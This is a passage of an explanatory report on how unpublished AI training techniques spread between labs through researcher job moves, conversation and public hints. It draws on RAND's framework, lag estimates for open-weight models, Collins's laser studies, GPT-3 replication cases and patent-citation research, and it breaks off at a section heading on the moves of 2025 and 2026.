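# How unpublished AI techniques spread through people: job moves, conversation, public hints and trade-secret cases

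## Unpublished techniques, frontier labs and followers

Companies that build large AI models improve their results partly by buying more chips and gathering more data, and partly by finding techniques that make better use of both, such as a network design, a training recipe or a way to run a finished model cheaply. The leading companies publish few details of their newest techniques, but other developers tend to produce models of similar ability within months. Some of what those developers need may reach them through researchers who change employers, talk to friends at other companies or reveal too much in public.

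### What counts as a technique

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research nonprofit RAND, defines "algorithmic insights" as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system, for instance by making it more capable, more efficient or easier to deploy. It sorts these insights into three classes, according to the stage at which a developer applies them.

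Training techniques shape a model before and while it learns from its main body of data. The best known is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Older designs processed a text one word at a time and kept a running summary. A transformer relates all the words in a passage to each other at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

Post-training techniques change a model after that first, expensive stage, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. The gains from post-training can be large. The Chinese company Z.ai kept the previous version's base model for GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, and credited every improvement to more post-training,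 according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

Inference and deployment techniques matter once a finished model is answering users. A simple example is quantization, in which the developer stores the model's numbers less precisely so that the model uses less memory and costs less to run, ideally with little loss of quality.

All three examples are now public, as any familiar example has to be. The discussion below is about techniques that a lab still keeps secret, and outsiders cannot list them.

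Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with only last year's techniques would need nearly three times as much computing to match one with this year's. The estimate is an average over about a decade, and the advantage from a single technique can last anywhere from weeks to years.

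DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the usual example of how techniques can help a company with fewer chips. Its V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several tests with, by public accounts, about a tenth of the computing and budget, and the RAND team credits new techniques with at least part of that. But DeepSeek's much-repeated figure of $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run, not the earlier research, and analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

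A technique differs from a model's weights, its data and the chips it runs on. Weights are the numbers a model has learned, stored in a file. A thief with the file and suitable hardware can run the model at once, but has only that one model. Someone who learns a technique gets no model and needs chips, data and capable engineers to use it, but can then apply it to every model they build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use human feedback as an example: a rival that had obtained the method before its publication could have improved each later generation of its own models.

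The RAND definition leaves out raw data, though a new method for cleaning data counts as a technique. It also leaves out general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built it into its own implementation. The boundaries are not entirely clear, because an expert with access to a model's weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

### Written and tacit know-how

Techniques are harder for a lab to protect than model weights. A lab can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, but the same training recipe may exist in code, in internal documentation and in the memory of the people who developed it. Some techniques fit into a few sentences, while others take tens of thousands of lines of code.

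Some of what people know is not written down anywhere. A bread recipe gives the flour, water, temperature and time, and anyone can copy it. An experienced baker also knows from the feel of the dough when to stop kneading, but would struggle to explain this in words a beginner could use. This kind of knowledge is called tacit, a term that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell.

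Training a large model takes both written and tacit knowledge. Code and settings are written down, and the results of past experiments usually are too. Knowing which small experiments will hold up at a hundred times the scale is mostly tacit, as is judging whether an odd fluctuation in a long training run is a reason to stop it.

An unpublished technique may still be fully written down inside a lab, in which case one copied document is enough to give it away. Tacit know-how generally spreads only when the person who has it moves, or when others work alongside that person for a while. Much unpublished knowledge falls between the two, because a researcher could explain it in ten minutes but nobody has bothered to write it up.

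Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how hard it is to pass on. Participants in a May 2025 RAND workshop for AI and security specialists thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The idea could leak that way, but the listener might not be able to make it work.

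### Frontier labs and followers in December 2026

A frontier lab is a developer whose models are at or near the best in the world. At the end of 2026, the main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many test results into one score, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in mid-November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The order changes quickly. Three weeks earlier, a different Anthropic model was first, one point ahead of OpenAI's best.

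A follower is a developer behind the frontier that adopts techniques first used elsewhere. The most visible followers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) alongside the American company Meta. Amazon released the weights of a large model, Ergo, on 1 December.

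Lambert separates open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Followers also have unpublished techniques, because a developer can release a model without revealing how it was trained. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

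The lag is the time between a frontier lab reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated it by taking each major open-weight model's score on a composite index and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

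This number depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 (July 2026) was 95 days behind, which does not look like a trend in either direction. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months for January to May 2026.

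Epoch's estimate for cybersecurity is longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) reported in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on their index of hacking and defence skills, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. An earlier study by the British government's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

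The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches it overall with a model from December 2025, but on cyber skills with one from February 2026. CAISI therefore places the follower closer to the frontier on cyber than overall, while Epoch places it further behind on cyber. Because the two disagree, the difference between fields doesn't support strong conclusions.

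The kind of test probably matters more. Developers can train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, which may inflate their models' scores. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that most of it used private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, although the firm also replaced several of the tests. A three-month lag is best treated as the low end of a range.

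These figures describe capabilities, and techniques may spread faster or slower. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The technique behind a score can therefore be much older than the score. A follower may also know a technique for months before it has the chips to use it, or may reach the same score by another method. The figures compare only open-weight with closed models, so they leave out what the frontier labs learn from one another.

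### How a technique reaches a follower

A technique in use at one lab can come to a follower by eight routes:

- The lab publishes it in a paper or a technical report, as the leading labs now do only sparingly.
- A developer releases a model's weights, and others study the file to work out parts of the design.
- A follower trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice that goes by the name of distillation, and so gains some of the ability without the recipe.
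- An intruder or an employee copies files that contain the technique.
- The follower's own researchers discover the technique independently.
- A researcher takes a job with the follower and brings along skill and memory.
- Researchers from different companies talk, at a conference, over dinner or on the phone.
- A lab gives something away in public, through an employee's remark or through the way its product behaves, and outsiders infer the rest.

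This report covers job moves, conversation and public hints, as well as trade-secret law, which limits what employees may take with them or pass on. It covers stolen files only when the person who takes them works or used to work for the lab.

In practice, the routes are hard to separate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' example of an idea that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. A follower that built one after seeing a rival's started from a public hint but still had to do its own research. It may also have hired someone with relevant experience, or trained on the rival model's outputs. Outsiders cannot tell from the finished model alone how much each of these contributed.

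Hiring is no easier to interpret. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, joined OpenAI in June 2026, as Louie noted in *TAI #210*. His move is not evidence that he brought any former employer's secrets with him, since a researcher of his standing would be worth hiring for his judgement alone.

The first question is how much of followers' knowledge comes through people. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists among the group's work an April 2026 newsletter on whether Chinese and open-model companies can keep up with the frontier. The newsletter includes both distillation and talent as possible means of doing so. Either could play a large part even if the lag is short.

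The second question is whether labs can limit the flow without losing the people they want. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that, at the highest levels of protection, securing techniques will hurt productivity more than securing weights. A lab can keep weights on an isolated server while most of its staff work as before, but to protect what its researchers know, it has to restrict whom they talk to, what they read and where they travel.

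## What a follower must learn before a technique works

Limits on what researchers may say protect a lab only to the extent that their words would help a rival. A follower that overhears a good idea still has to make it work in its own training system. That requires several other things, some of which nobody could explain in a casual conversation.

### The parts of know-how

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is public, so it can illustrate each part.

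| What the follower needs | Example from human feedback | What can carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that it works | Training on people's preferences makes a model much more useful | A sentence |
| The idea | Teach a second model to predict what people prefer, then train the first model to please it | A few sentences |
| The detailed recipe | How many comparisons to collect, how to instruct the people who make them, how far the model may drift from its starting point | A document or code |
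| What failed | Settings under which the model earned high ratings with long or flattering answers | A document if somebody wrote one, otherwise memory |
| Skill in tuning and debugging at scale | Judging from a run's graphs whether rising ratings mean better answers | Mostly a person |
| Infrastructure and computing power | Software that runs several models together on many chips, and the chips | Code and money, plus people to keep it all running |

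It is easy to underrate how much it helps to know that something works. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), the sociologist Harry Collins quotes a physicist whose laboratory regularly built helium–neon lasers as staff projects. The physicist said that starting one took so much patience that nobody would have believed it possible without already knowing it was, but "once you know it will go you can do it". A team that knows a rival has succeeded will treat its own early failures as mistakes to fix, and will keep going longer. The outsiders who reconstructed AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model of protein structure, knew that it worked and had some public clues. So did those who later reconstructed OpenAI's reasoning models.

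A recipe is longer than an idea and depends on exact numbers, so it is easy to pass on in a file but hard to remember. An engineer who changes jobs may remember that one setting had to be surprisingly low, but not its value.

Papers mostly describe the version that worked. A list of what the lab tried first can be just as useful to a follower, because each failed attempt is an experiment the follower can skip. Labs can write this knowledge down. When Meta released OPT-175B, its imitation of OpenAI's GPT-3, Koura, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) also published their logbook of infrastructure problems from training. Few other developers have published such a logbook.

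Skill at large-scale training is harder to write down, because it includes finding faults that no recipe would warn about. OpenAI staff gave an example in a recorded discussion about GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025. Its training run had several faults that looked unrelated but came from a rare bug in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in the open-source library PyTorch, as Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* also reports. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the discussion, the engineers had voted on the likely cause, and this bug got the fewest votes. Somebody found it by reading code that most users never run, and one fix cleared all the symptoms.

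Infrastructure also goes out of date. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same system as GPT-4. If OpenAI had to rework its own system for its next model, a follower with different chips would almost certainly have to rework it too.

### The TEA laser

The classic evidence on what documents leave out comes from physics. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The laser needs an even electrical discharge through the gas, but at that pressure the current tends to arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in 1968 by sending very short pulses across the laser's axis, and announced the device in early 1970, after two years of official secrecy.

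In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He asked each one for the names of others. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a check of grant applications and a literature search turned up no others. He interviewed the laboratories' members at length, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories involved.

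Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The omissions were partly deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that its articles always gave enough detail to prove the achievement but too little for anyone to repeat it.

The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser. Collins counted twelve such transfers. In four of them, a person moved for a longer period as a visiting fellow, student or temporary worker, and the others relied on visits and telephone calls. He also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

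The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, much of it for instruments that any laser laboratory owned, so money was not the obstacle. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Even a friendly host could not guarantee success, because the experts themselves did not know which details mattered. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make them at all. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation among the British groups would have saved about six months and £2,000 on the electrodes alone, but they saw each other as competitors. Some hosts answered every question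 truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask left without the information they needed.

In his 2001 article, Collins distinguished five kinds of knowledge that personal contact can pass on:

- Concealed knowledge is what experts keep to themselves, or what a journal has no room for.
- Mismatched salience means that the two sides attend to different details, so the expert doesn't mention the important one and the learner doesn't ask.
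- Ostensive knowledge is what an expert has to show or point at, because words and diagrams don't convey it.
- Unrecognized knowledge is a habit that matters although nobody has noticed that it does. A visitor may copy it without either side being aware of it.
- Uncognized knowledge is an ability such as speaking one's own language grammatically, which people have without knowing how they do it.

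Telling a lab's staff to keep quiet mainly affects concealed knowledge. To pass on the other four kinds, even an employee who wanted to share everything would have to work beside the learner for a while. The article's main case is a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after a blow, which Western laboratories failed to match for about 20 years. A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but the group still couldn't match the result. It got its first high reading in June 1999, during the physicist's second visit.

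Collins warned that the laser suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. The sample is also small, and laboratories could rediscover the technique independently. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more complex version of the laser.

### Where the comparison with machine learning fails

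Unlike a laser, code can be copied exactly. One British group built what it believed was a perfect copy of a working laser, but could not make it run and gave up. A copied program usually behaves the same as the original, given the same data, libraries and chips. It also includes knowledge its author did not recognize, because even the settings the author never thought about are in the file. Collins describes something similar in physics, where a "turnkey" package eventually replaces the skill an experiment once needed.

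Results are also quicker to check in AI. The more complex TEA laser could take several weeks to build, while an AI team can train dozens of small models side by side, each with one change, and compare their scores within days.

But these differences help a follower less than they seem to. A researcher who obeys the law leaves the code behind when changing jobs and takes only ideas, memories of what went wrong, and skill, which are what the laser builders exchanged. The quick checks use small models, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one or make its training unstable. Errors can also be harder to notice than in a laser, which either lights or doesn't. A training program with a bug often runs to the end and produces a model somewhat worse than it should be.

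### How GPT-3 spread

GPT-3 is a closer comparison. OpenAI described the 175-billion-parameter language model in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Ben Cottier traced what happened next in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 series of case studies for Rethink Priorities. The series covers nine models, including GPT-3, and Cottier judged seven of them to be of GPT-3's type and two to be clearly weaker. Followers have long since overtaken GPT-3, but few later cases are as well documented.

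| Model | Developer | Training finished | What held it back, in Cottier's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and Chinese partners | Late 2020 | Too little training, for lack of time or money or because of a technical fault |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | Little, as DeepMind had already begun to build larger models |
| PaLM | Google | About November 2021 | Low interest in larger language models, not a lack of means |
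| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, an independent research collective | January 2022 | Too few chips, so the model was far smaller than GPT-3 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | The cost of computing and the difficulty of finding experienced engineers |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration started by Hugging Face | July 2022 | Computing power, until French state agencies provided a supercomputer |

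DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 after seven months. Meta took 23 months to train and publish OPT-175B, and Cottier judges it to be the first developer that set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeeded.

Across the cases, Cottier ranked access to computing power as the largest obstacle and engineering expertise second. He estimated that computing for an average project cost 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 81 times. But salaries understate the expertise obstacle, because they don't reflect how hard it is to find people who have trained such a model before.

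Money and skill could partly replace each other. Rethink Priorities estimated that with a total computing budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3. With about $10 million, four people with two years of joint experience on models of at least a billion parameters would have been enough, because they could afford more failed attempts and less efficient training.

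The strongest followers, Google and DeepMind, already had the chips, data and engineers. By Cottier's account, they were slower than OpenAI to see how useful a model like GPT-3 would be and how predictably models improve with size. They mainly needed to learn from OpenAI that the approach worked. Cottier guessed that without the published papers, it would have taken another six months, with a range of one to 18 months, for anyone else to discover either GPT-3's abilities or the regularities behind them.

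Personal contact also helped. Stella Biderman, one of the main developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that her team had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The team had trained several smaller models first, so they knew what to ask.

Cottier calls the cumulative effect of small releases a "diffusion cascade". Even when a lab keeps its model closed, other developers publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods, and each release fills a gap for the next team. For example, OpenAI did not release the software that trained GPT-3, but NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, a tool that did a similar job. The developers of OPT-175B, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B all used it or adapted its code. Cottier considers such tools the most important driver of the cascade, ahead of the details that accumulate across research papers. They let followers use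 published code for work that would otherwise require skill. One lab's secrecy does little to stop the cascade, because other developers publish what that lab withholds.

Two things limit what the cases can show about 2026. Cottier later wrote that he would probably no longer count OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3, because users found it much worse despite similar scores on some tests. If those users were right, the first full copy took even longer. More importantly, the ideas behind GPT-3 were public, so they could not be the bottleneck for a team like Meta's. Cottier ranked computing power and skill as the main bottlenecks for followers who already had the paper, so his ranking doesn't show how much a missing idea would have delayed them.

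### Properties of the technique itself

How far a leak helps also depends on the technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe techniques by six properties, four of which affect how hard they are to keep secret:

- Size is the amount of information in the technique. One person can memorize a short trick but not a large engineering system.
- Access is the number of people who need the technique for their work. A new training method is of little use to a lab whose engineers may not see it, and everyone who does see it could pass it on.
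- Medium is where the technique exists, for instance in code, in slides for managers or only in someone's head. It determines whether a rival would have to copy a file or start a conversation.
- Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the product. A subtle change to training may leave no visible trace.

Two more properties affect how much a rival would want the technique. Transferability is how well it works in other models and on other hardware. Shelf life is how long it gives an advantage, which ends when something better replaces it or someone else discovers it independently.

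Transferability partly explains why the RAND team found no strong link between a technique's value and how easy it is to protect. A technique that doesn't depend on the details of any one system is useful in many, and there is less to explain. The transformer's central operation fits in a one-line formula, and developers use it for text, images and proteins. A data pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, written for one company's servers, is much harder to pass on and much less useful to anyone else.

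Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who lacks the means to use a training recipe could still sell it to a better-equipped developer. One technique may exist in several media at once, so each of RAND's five security levels combines many safeguards instead of matching particular safeguards to particular kinds of technique.

### An invented example: what a hint is worth

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a follower knows that a rival has found a change that makes training cheaper. The follower has a list of forty candidate changes, exactly one of which works, and testing each on a small model costs 1% as much as a full training run. If the follower tests them in random order until one works, the right one is equally likely to be in any position from 1 to 40. The expected number of tests is (40 + 1) / 2 = 20.5, which together cost 20.5% as much as a full training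 run.

Then someone from the rival lab mentions at a party that the change has to do with long texts. Only five candidates fit that description, so the expected number of tests falls to (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. The remark saves the follower 17.5% of a training run.

Even an unreliable hint can save tests. If the hint is wrong, the follower wastes five tests and then searches the other 35 candidates, which takes 18 more on average, for a total of 23. If the hint has an even chance of being right, the expected number of tests is 13, halfway between 3 and 23, which is still well below the 20.5 expected without a hint.

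Just knowing that the rival succeeded helps the follower, although it does not shorten the list. Suppose the working change would save the follower half a training run. Before the news, the follower thinks there is only a 10% chance that anything on the list works. Its first test then has a 0.25% chance of success, so the test would save an expected 0.13% of a run but use 1%, and starting would be foolish. Once the follower knows that one of the forty works, it can expect to use 20.5% of a run on tests to save 50%.

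But the follower must do more than find the right change. Suppose they then need three larger trials, each costing 10% of a training run, to find settings that work at scale, followed by the full run. The whole project costs 20.5 + 30 + 100 = 150.5% of a training run without the hint and 133% with it, a saving of about 12%. With or without the hint, the follower needs the same chips for the final run and the same engineers to keep it going. The hint may save even less time than money, because a follower with enough chips can run all forty tests at once and finish the search as quickly as with five.

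Suppose the follower gets no hint but hires an engineer experienced at bringing changes to full scale, who needs one larger trial where the existing team would need three. That saves 20% of a run, slightly more than the hint did, even if the engineer never mentions the former employer's change. If the list of candidates were longer or the larger trials took less compute, the hint would save more than the engineer.

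## Researchers who change labs

The engineer in that example never mentions the former employer's change, and a careful engineer at a real company wouldn't either. The hiring lab still gets someone who has seen such runs go wrong. How much more a real recruit brings depends on the law, what the new colleagues ask, and how old the knowledge is when someone uses it.

### What a recruit can bring

In the United States, departing employees may keep using their general skill and experience, including what they learned at the old employer's expense. They may not use or disclose its trade secrets, whether they copied them to a drive or remember them. General skill and trade secrets are hard to tell apart. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1962 of the "enormous difficulties" of defining an item of information and distinguishing it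 from others that sound similar.

A new colleague might propose an experiment that a recruit watched fail at the old lab. The recruit could spare the new lab that experiment by describing the failed run, but this may well disclose a secret. Saying that the idea sounds unpromising and suggesting another would also spare the lab the experiment, and the recruit may then only be exercising the judgement they were hired for.

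The team can ask a recruit many useful questions without seeking a former employer's secrets. For example, it can ask which of two plans the recruit would choose, how many people a project needs or what to check first when a training run becomes unstable. Other questions may seek those secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

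Collins described how the laser builders' visitors sometimes learned nothing because they didn't know what to ask. A recruit also avoids this problem, since someone who works with a team for a year can see a mistake as it happens and correct it.

Knowledge of specific techniques goes out of date quickly. At the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months. A recruit who left a lab three months ago would then know techniques that need about 30% more computing than the newest ones, and one who left two years ago would know techniques that need about eight times as much. Old knowledge can also mislead, since an idea that failed on one generation of chips and data may work on the next. Skill at finding faults in a training run across thousands of chips probably lasts longer, because it doesn't depend on particular settings.

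### Studies of learning by hiring

Management researchers have studied such moves mainly through patents, because a patent names both the inventor and the company that owns it. An inventor who patents first for one company and later for another has probably changed jobs. If the second company's new patents cite the inventor's old ones, the company has probably built on that earlier work.

An early study by Almeida and Kogut (1999) found that semiconductor knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, where engineers often changed employers but seldom moved away, according to the summary in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003). One of these regions was Silicon Valley, where annual staff turnover at electronics companies in the 1970s was above 35%, and as high as 59% in small firms, according to figures cited by Singh and Agrawal. But a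 comparison of regions cannot establish that engineers spread knowledge by changing jobs, because a thriving region may have more job changes and more local knowledge sharing without one causing the other.

Song and colleagues therefore followed 28 individual engineers who had patented for American chip companies and later for Korean or Taiwanese ones, where they filed 82 more patents. To see whether the engineers drew on their old employers' work, the team compared the patents the engineers cited with similar patents they did not cite. The engineers cited their old employers' patents more often than chance would explain. The sample is small and includes only people who kept patenting after they moved.

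In a companion paper, *Learning-by-hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied when such transfers are most likely, again using the patents of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with the engineer when the hiring firm depended less on its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core areas.

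That seems to conflict with another point in Song and colleagues' work on Korea and Taiwan, that a company needs some experience of a technology before it can absorb more. Both can be true if a recruit helps most at a company that knows enough to use the recruit's knowledge but doesn't yet have it. If AI labs are similar, a move between two frontier labs with similar methods would transfer less knowledge than a move from either of them to a capable lab behind the frontier. A frontier lab could still gain a lot from a rival's specialist in something it had neglected.

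In the most detailed of these studies, Singh and Agrawal asked how much more a company uses a recruit's earlier inventions after the recruit arrives. They took 3,976 patents applied for between 1981 and 1990, each by a single inventor who later moved to another company. They paired each one with a patent from the same year and technical class whose inventor did not move, then counted how often the hiring company cited each patent in the years before and after the move.

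The pairing is necessary because companies tend to recruit people whose work already interests them. Before the move, the future employer cited the recruit's patents 0.0140 times a year on average and the comparison patents 0.0051 times. Afterwards the rates were 0.0396 and 0.0061. The gap grew from 0.0089 to 0.0335, so the move accounts for at most the increase of 0.0246 citations a year.

With more controls, Singh and Agrawal's main estimate is an increase of 0.0283, or 202% of the rate before the move. The final version (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) puts the increase at 219%. If they had looked only at citations after the move, they would have estimated 484%, because they would have counted the new employer's existing interest as an effect of hiring.

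The rate tripled from a very low starting point. At 0.0396 citations a year, a company cites any one of its recruit's old patents about once in 25 years.

The recruits themselves made many of the extra citations, by building on their own earlier work in the new job. In a more closely matched sample of 2,543 of the movers' patents, recruits accounted for 46% of the increase, people who had already shared a patent with them for 22%, and everyone else at the company for 32%. For at least eight years, recruits were still involved in more than a third of the company's citations to those patents.

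Singh and Agrawal therefore warn against assuming that a company learns whatever its recruits know. Often a recruit just goes on using their own ideas, and the company could lose much of the benefit if that person left. This puts the recruit in a strong position to demand more pay.

They are cautious about cause and effect. A company moving into a new field may plan both to hire a specialist and to use that specialist's ideas, and it might have used the ideas even without the hire. In the closely matched sample, citations did not rise in the two years before the move, so any such plan would have had to take effect at about the same time as the hire.

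The percentages may not carry over to AI. When a recruit adds an improvement to a lab's shared training code, everyone who starts a run with that code benefits, whether or not they understand the change, so ideas could spread through an AI lab much faster than through the companies in this sample. Judgement about what to try next is harder to put into code, and AI labs may depend just as much on one person for it.

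### What a patent citation can measure

The citations in a patent come only partly from the inventor. Applicants must disclose the earlier inventions they know about, and examiners at the patent office add others. Alcácer and Gittelman (2006) found in *Patent citations as a measure of knowledge flows* that examiners inserted two thirds of the citations on the average patent, and all of them on 40% of patents.

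Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000), in *The Meaning of Patent Citations*, asked inventors what patent citations meant. They asked each inventor in one group of 166 about three earlier patents, and the questionnaire presented all three as cited by the inventor's own patent. That patent cited only two of them, and the third was a placebo from the same field and year.

The inventors gave more than 80% of the placebo patents the lowest possible score for familiarity. Of the patents they had actually cited, they were highly familiar with 28%, had learned of 38% before or during their own work, and first heard of nearly a third from the survey. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that about half of all citations did not correspond to any communication that the inventors were aware of.

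Citations are thus a noisy but informative measure. The noise does less harm to a study like Singh and Agrawal's, because examiners add citations both before and after a move, and to both groups of patents. Such a study could still be biased because recruits know their own old patents and have to disclose the relevant ones, so some apparent reuse may be routine legal disclosure. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse (2016), in *Patent Citation Data in Social Science Research*, also warn of distortions from differences between patent offices, periods and technologies, and from applicants who cite strategically.

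The main limitation of these studies for understanding unpublished techniques is that patents are public. A company has to describe an invention to patent it, so it keeps its secrets out of patents. The hiring companies could have read the recruits' patents without hiring anyone, but they used the ideas much more once the inventor had joined. This fits Collins's finding that documents alone were not enough to build a laser. Secrets could move with people more often than patented ideas do, because a rival has no other easy way to get them, or less often, because the recruit risks a lawsuit. These studies can't show which is true because they rely on citations, and companies don't cite secrets.

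### Studies of AI workers

More recent studies use online career profiles instead of patents. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of about 535 million employment records in 58 countries. For each year from 2010 to 2022, it counts the people who left an AI job at one listed company for another listed company in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia).

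AI hiring became more concentrated. The top tenth of recruiting companies took 55.8% of the people leaving AI jobs in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022, approaching the share in other jobs, which stayed near 83%. In the United States, companies at the centre of the AI network were also less likely to keep their place from one year to the next (72.6%) than those at the centre of the network for other jobs (90.5%).

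Li and colleagues then measured each company's position with PageRank, a method Google developed to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it hires from other companies that score highly. When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value, roughly the market's price for the whole business including its debt, was about 2.3% higher the next year. This estimate accounts for workforce size, assets and fixed differences between companies. The link to earnings was weaker.

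The team also looked at companies that rose sharply in the ranking. Over the following years, these gained about 10% in value relative to similar companies, although the margin of error extends almost to zero. Recruits may have brought valuable knowledge. Li and colleagues also consider that a company with good prospects may attract both researchers and investors. They acknowledge that financial outcomes do not directly measure the transfer of knowledge.

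The data also cover frontier AI research poorly. The network leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private companies, while JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors are among its ten most central American members. A job counts as an AI job if its title or description contains at least one of 213 terms, so the network includes many people who apply AI in a bank or a shop. Most of them would have no frontier training recipes to pass on.

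Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used about 460 million job records from the same provider, for 2010 to 2023, to study productivity at 3,502 listed American companies. They scored each company by the average share of staff working on AI at the firms it recruited its AI workers from. A company that hired half its AI workers from a firm where 2% of the staff worked on AI, and half from a firm where 4% did, would score 3%. They then tested whether companies with higher scores had higher sales for the same materials, capital and labour.

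They did, but the contribution was small, around 0.5%. If this is the elasticity in their equation, a company that doubled its score would have about 0.35% more sales. Earlier studies put the contribution from ordinary information technology workers at 2% to 3%, but those workers made up about 2% of the workforce and AI workers only 0.2%. Wang and colleagues therefore consider the AI effect two to three times as large per worker.

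They also report that the benefit comes mainly from hiring out of "flat" organizations, with few layers of management. This is hard to accept because they measure flatness by dividing a firm's total staff by its number of management levels, of which they count at most twelve. A company with 100,000 employees and ten levels scores 10,000, while a startup with 50 employees and five levels scores 10, so the company counts as far flatter. The result may therefore largely reflect the size of the firms the hires came from.

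Both teams observe that a worker changed employers and that the new employer later had a higher value or higher sales, but they don't observe whether a technique moved too. The worker could have brought a secret technique or could simply have been good at the job. Wang and colleagues do more to isolate the effect of hiring, for instance by using differences between American states in how strictly courts enforce non-competes, but we couldn't tell what the recruits knew even from a perfect estimate of that effect.

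### The moves of 2025 and 2026

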